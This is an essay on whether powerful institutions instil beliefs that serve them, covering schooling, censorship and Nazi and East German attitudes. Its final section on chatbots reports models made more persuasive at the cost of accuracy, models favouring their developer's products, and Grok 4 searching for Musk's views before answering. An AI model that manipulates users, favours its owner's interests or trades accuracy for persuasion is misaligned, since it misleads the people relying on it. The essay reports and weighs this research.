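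One benefit is self-respect. A woman who gave up her career to raise children may ask why it had to be her, and the question hurts less if she believes that women belong at home. A worker who thinks his employer treats him fairly doesn't have to feel used. People who think their society is inevitable spend less time thinking about the lives they might have had.

The other benefit is motivation. Kogelmann describes a woman in a sexist society who believes that women should look and act feminine. She makes the considerable effort this takes, which may get her better jobs and a wider choice of partners. If she saw through the ideal, she might make less effort and lose some of these opportunities. Her belief also does almost no harm by itself, because one more believer barely strengthens the system. He compares it to driving one more inefficient car on a warming planet.

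People can't believe just anything that would comfort them, but they can avoid finding out that they are wrong. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder, seldom take the test for it. The untested greatly underestimate their risk and plan their lives as if they had none, but those who test positive change their plans. Similarly, a slave can't believe that the law treats everyone equally, because he constantly sees that it doesn't. But a woman may be able to believe that the roles of men and women are natural, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against this.

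Some evidence fits this account. Brandt and colleagues found that low-status people with higher self-esteem saw the system as more legitimate, and Valdes and colleagues found that people satisfied with their lives justified it more. But each study questioned people only once, so believing in the system may make people happier, or happy people may be readier to think well of it. Valdes and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but accept that the influence could run both ways.

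### When criticism does harm

If Kogelmann is right, good arguments won't be enough, because people who want to keep a comforting belief will change the channel when someone attacks it, or find another church if their preacher does. He admits he doesn't know how critics could reach them.

He also worries that critics can harm the people they persuade. He thinks it is best to live in a free society, second best to live in an oppressive one and believe in it, and worst to live in an oppressive one and see through it. A critic who persuades a few people will usually move them from second best to worst, because a few people can seldom bring down a system.

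Suppose a woman's life is worth 10 to her in a free society, 4 in an oppressive society that she believes in, and 3 in the same oppressive society once she has seen through it. Suppose also that the society will become free only if criticism succeeds, which has probability *p*. Criticism then gives her 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 4 she would have without it only if *p* is greater than one in seven.

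The argument depends on the belief being useful to the person who holds it, and many such beliefs aren't. A daughter who wrongly thinks the law forbids her to open a bank account can benefit from learning the truth even if nothing else changes. Critics can also offer something in place of the comfort they take away. Consciousness raising, for instance, may help a woman stop blaming herself for her unhappiness. Kogelmann also grants that some people would rather know the truth even if it makes them less happy.

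### Which groups, and which beliefs?

The evidence is weakest for the claim that oppressed people generally consider their society just. Many don't, and in most countries the worse off are no more likely than the better off to think it is.

Scott's thin version is the separate claim that people think their position is inevitable. Brandt and colleagues expected that low-status people who thought differences in power would last would see the system as more legitimate, but found that they saw it as less legitimate. The study used only two questions to measure whether people thought the differences would last, and the measure wasn't very reliable. Still, the result makes sense, since an injustice may seem worse if it is never going to end. Believing that nothing will change could still keep people from acting, as Gaventa thought it did in Clear Fork.

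There is better evidence that some groups absorb a low opinion of themselves. *Moderators of Intergroup Evaluation in Disadvantaged Groups* (Essien, Calanchini and Degner, 2021) analysed the answers of 715,721 online participants in 14 countries. Some tests asked people directly which group they preferred, and others measured how quickly they could pair each group with good or bad words. On average, members of disadvantaged groups favoured their own group or neither when asked directly, but favoured the advantaged group on the speed tests.

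The speed tests are hard to interpret, because someone who has heard "old" and "bad" together all her life may pair them quickly without agreeing that old people are worse. The direct answers are more informative, and they varied by group. Disadvantaged groups defined by religion or sexual orientation consistently favoured themselves on both kinds of test, whereas those defined by age or weight consistently favoured the advantaged group, even when asked directly.

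Scott's point about isolation may help explain the difference. Members of a religious minority usually grow up among people who share their faith and think well of it. Fat people often grow up in families and schools where most people are thinner, and may hear the same poor opinion of fatness from everyone they know. Many old people formed their opinion of the old before they were old themselves.

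## Can states and AI developers instil values that serve them?

Governments plan what children learn at school and often write down why, whereas nobody had to plan the low opinion that many old people have of old age. When someone instils a value on purpose, a critic doesn't need the hidden mechanism that Rosen asked for, but she still has to find out whether the value serves the state, whether the state's teaching produced it, and whether people kept it after the teaching stopped.

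### Why governments built schools

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that governments in Europe and Latin America built mass primary schooling largely to make the poor obedient. In many of these countries, most children were in primary school before democracy was introduced, so pressure from voters can't explain why the schools were built. Governments often expanded schooling after a civil war or revolt had frightened them. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the victorious government expanded primary schooling more in the provinces that had rebelled.

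A government might also build schools to placate rebels, or because it wants soldiers who can read orders. Paglayan's case therefore relies on what politicians said at the time and what the schools taught, both of which emphasised moral instruction and respect for authority. Like the mill owner's minutes, this evidence shows what rulers hoped schools would do, but not whether the schools did it.

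### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province introduced new politics textbooks in its high schools. The government was open about their purpose. The chair of the committee that rewrote them called the politics textbook "spiritual material" that would influence a whole generation. Pupils now read that political participation stays orderly only under Communist Party leadership, and that unregulated markets cause waste, chaos and inequality.

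In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) made use of the staggered introduction of the new textbooks. Provinces switched in different years, and each switched only for pupils just starting high school. Two pupils in the same town who started a year apart could therefore study different books for all three years. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces.

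Suppose that in a province that switched, the first pupils to use the new books trust officials 0.3 points more than the pupils a year ahead of them. If trust also rose by 0.1 points between the same two year groups in provinces that didn't switch, the researchers would attribute the remaining 0.2 points to the books. This comparison rules out lasting differences between provinces and nationwide changes as explanations for the remaining rise.

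Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. The government wanted all of these effects. The differences were about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, so the opinions of the two groups overlapped heavily. On the median question, about 8 per cent of the students who would otherwise not have held the government's view adopted it because of the new books.

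The government didn't get everything it wanted. The books had no clear effect on students' sense of being Chinese or their views of ethnic minorities, and support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all.

The students don't seem to have just given the answers they thought the authorities wanted, because the questions didn't resemble exam questions and 65 per cent of the students rated their trust in local government at the midpoint of the scale or lower. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and other people hadn't changed, so the books hadn't made them more trusting in general.

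Some of the change may have come from learning facts. The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. Learning this gave them a reason, though perhaps not a very good one, to think China more democratic than they had supposed. Their greater trust in officials is harder to justify in this way, because the books offered little evidence that officials were honest beyond the government's own assurances.

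This is strong evidence that the state caused the change, but weaker evidence that the change serves the state, since the students' political activity hardly differed. Cantoni and colleagues also found, in a survey of the wider Chinese public, that people who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a protest or refused to pay taxes. But those people may have better officials, and so less reason to protest.

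The effects also appeared in older students, who had been out of school longer, so the effects lasted at least into university. But the Chinese state never gave up control of schools or the press, so the study doesn't show what would happen if it gave up that control.

### Beijing students get past the censors

Two of the same economists, Chen and Yang, came closer to testing that in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018). They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. Some students already paid for software that gets round internet censorship. Chen and Yang gave similar software to a random selection of the others and compared them with students who went without it.

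Free access alone made very little difference. Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. But for the first four months of the experiment, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to visit these sites. They first sent newsletters about them, which had little effect. Then they set four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Many of these students kept reading the paper after the payments stopped, and about 23 per cent of those who received both the software and the encouragement paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

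By then these students were more sceptical of the government, less satisfied with its performance and more likely to want changes in Chinese institutions. Chen and Yang ranked everyone in the study by their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans. The combination of access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to about the 55th. These students were more likely to plan to go to graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

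So censorship does help to keep in place some beliefs that suit the government, partly because students don't look for anything else. Before the experiment, they tended to think that foreign papers would add little to what they could read at home, but a few dollars were enough to change that. Marx and Engels's argument about who owns the presses left out why people believe what they read. In Beijing, part of the reason seems to be that the students didn't realise how much they could learn from other sources.

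The new readers still got some things wrong. They became too pessimistic about the Shanghai stock market, and their forecasts of American growth, already too high, rose further. Reading a newspaper had freed them from some of the censors' influence but exposed them to the newspaper's, so a critic who debunks their earlier beliefs should be willing to examine their new ones too.

The experiment only partly tests whether beliefs fade when control ends, because the students still lived in China and got most of their news from Chinese sources. Their views changed within 18 months, but only after they had been paid to read other sources.

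### A hatred that outlived the Nazis

The Nazi state ended in 1945, so later German surveys can show whether its teaching outlasted it. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities. They compared people who grew up under the Nazis with people born earlier or later. Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

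About 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s met this strict definition of a committed anti-Semite, compared with about 4 per cent of everyone else. Their answers to a wider set of questions were also more hostile, by an average of about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. The difference had lasted more than fifty years after the Nazis lost power.

These children also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, which might have embittered them. But the increase was much greater in places where people had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Hardship wouldn't obviously have this effect, whereas children would probably accept Nazi teaching more easily if their parents and neighbours already agreed with it. This fits the finding that Nazi radio persuaded people mainly where they were already prejudiced.

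Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and the Hitler Youth mattered more than radio and film. They argue by elimination, having found that the number of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town didn't predict how far its children's attitudes had shifted. Almost every German child went to school, so nobody can compare those who did with those who didn't. The evidence that the Nazi state caused the hatred is therefore better than the evidence about which of its institutions did.

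Hatred of Jews was useful to the Nazi leaders while they were persecuting Jews. By 1996 it was no use to any German government, so benefit to the state can't explain why some people still hated Jews. Some of them had learned the hatred as children and never gave it up.

### What East Germans kept

East Germans lived under communism for about forty-five years and then abruptly joined a capitalist country. Surveys in 1997 and 2002 asked Germans who should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favoured a larger role for the state than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in what they stood to gain. This gap in attitudes was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and the economists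 calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added a survey from 2017. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that only or mostly the state should provide this security. By 2017 that gap had narrowed by 4 to 12 points, depending on the question. Most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones. Among people who took part in all three surveys, the gap did not narrow significantly after 2002. At the recent pace, East and West Germans would agree about support for the sick in about another 98 years. This forecast may be no more accurate than the earlier one, which also assumed a constant pace.

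Parents seem to have passed the view on. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and older people. Being born in the East made no clear difference in itself.

It is less clear that the East German state *taught* people this value. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination in schools as a possible cause. But people may also have come to rely on services the state provided, or turned to the state when unemployment rose after 1990. Allowing for local unemployment reduces the gap between East and West Germans but doesn't remove it. The surveys began seven years after reunification, so they don't show how large the gap was when the Wall fell.

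It is also unclear whether East Germans' belief in state support served the regime. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln looked separately at East Germans who had taken part in the demonstrations and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, even this group wanted more from the state than West Germans did on four of the five questions. People could believe, as the regime had taught them, that the state should look after the unemployed, and still protest against the regime.

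The man could also have good reasons for his belief. By 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans thought the state should provide for the unemployed. If a communist teacher had taught him this view, he could set her teaching aside and still find most of the arguments that West Germans found for it.

### What people take from chatbots

A company that runs a popular chatbot can also reach millions of people, and it decides how to train the chatbot that talks to them. The economist Yanis Varoufakis worries about one belief in particular. In UnHerd's *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026), he argues that we strengthen the owners of chatbots when we think of chatbots as conscious. His argument runs roughly like this:

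1. Chatbots will soon know our habits and worries in detail, and will talk to us more fluently than most people do.
2. Their owners will be able to use this to steer us towards whatever earns them the most money.
3. If we think a chatbot is a conscious companion, we will welcome its influence instead of resenting it.
4. So the belief that chatbots are conscious adds to their owners' power.

The third step needs evidence about how people behave, and Varoufakis offers none. He argues mainly by analogy with Richard Dawkins's metaphor of "selfish" genes, which he thinks misled people into crediting genes with motives. Dawkins is also his example of someone who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, after talking to Anthropic's Claude. But Varoufakis doesn't show that Anthropic intended Dawkins to believe this.

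The belief that chatbots are conscious might harm their owners. Varoufakis himself says that if chatbots were conscious moral agents, owning them would amount to slavery. Customers who took that seriously might want the companies to give up their chatbots. Even if the belief does make the owners richer, it could still be true, so Varoufakis needs an argument about chatbots themselves to show that they aren't conscious.

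Researchers have better evidence that chatbots can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. These methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in opinion remained.

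The researchers had told these models to persuade people, which most people don't expect when they ask a model for help with a letter. Jillian Fisher and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They gave Americans a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither, and asked them to use it while forming political opinions and making political decisions. Those given a biased model moved towards its side, even when they supported the other party.

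These experiments show that a developer could shift its users' opinions. A critic who claims that a developer has done this needs to show that its model favours views that serve the company, and that people who use the model come to share those views. Cantoni and colleagues could compare pupils whose textbooks differed because of the year they started school, but people choose their chatbots, so users who agree with a chatbot's answers may have chosen it for that reason.

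### What developers train into their models

Anyone who trains a model can influence what it says about politics. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) trained small language models on Marxist texts, mostly Trotskyist, and measured how far apart certain words were in them. Models represent words as positions in a mathematical space, where words with related meanings are supposed to lie close together. In one model, the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345, and the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385. He picked these pairs because they illustrated the point well, so we can't infer the size of the typical change from them.

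He also proposes that AI companies train their models to express what Marxists call the dominant ideology, because the companies are capitalist and want to protect their class interests. He says this "seems obvious" but doesn't test it. As he states it, the claim would also be hard to refute. He thinks models from the French company Mistral are slightly to the left of American ones, but adds in a footnote that they may still express the dominant ideology. Lenin had a similar problem when he counted everything that wasn't socialist as bourgeois. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to specify beforehand which model outputs would count against it.

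The evidence about states is firmer. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in public collections of training text. They gave an openly available model extra training on such material, after which it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. The extra-training experiment shows that propaganda can cause such a difference. But the propagandists may have been writing only for Chinese readers, in which case the state influenced the models without intending to.

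Some models have favoured the companies that made them. In *DarkBench* (2025), Esben Kran and colleagues tested models from five companies for manipulative habits, including a bias towards the developer's own products. They concluded that companies had designed some models to favour those products. Testing a model's outputs can reveal a bias, but showing that someone intended it requires evidence from inside the company.

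In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. xAI said the model had inferred that, as the company's product, it should look for what the company or Musk thought. The company then changed the model's instructions. If this account is right, the model was deferring to its owner although nobody had told it to. However, xAI had an interest in people believing that Musk hadn't ordered the searches.

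A developer also has to decide how to interpret a model's agreement with the values it was trained on. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic says that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. This resembles Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a power doesn't count if that power produced it, although Williams was asking whether a power is legitimate, not whether a document is correct. Anthropic also wants to know where Claude disagrees, which makes sense because a model that objects to what its developer trained it to accept is less likely to be just repeating its training.
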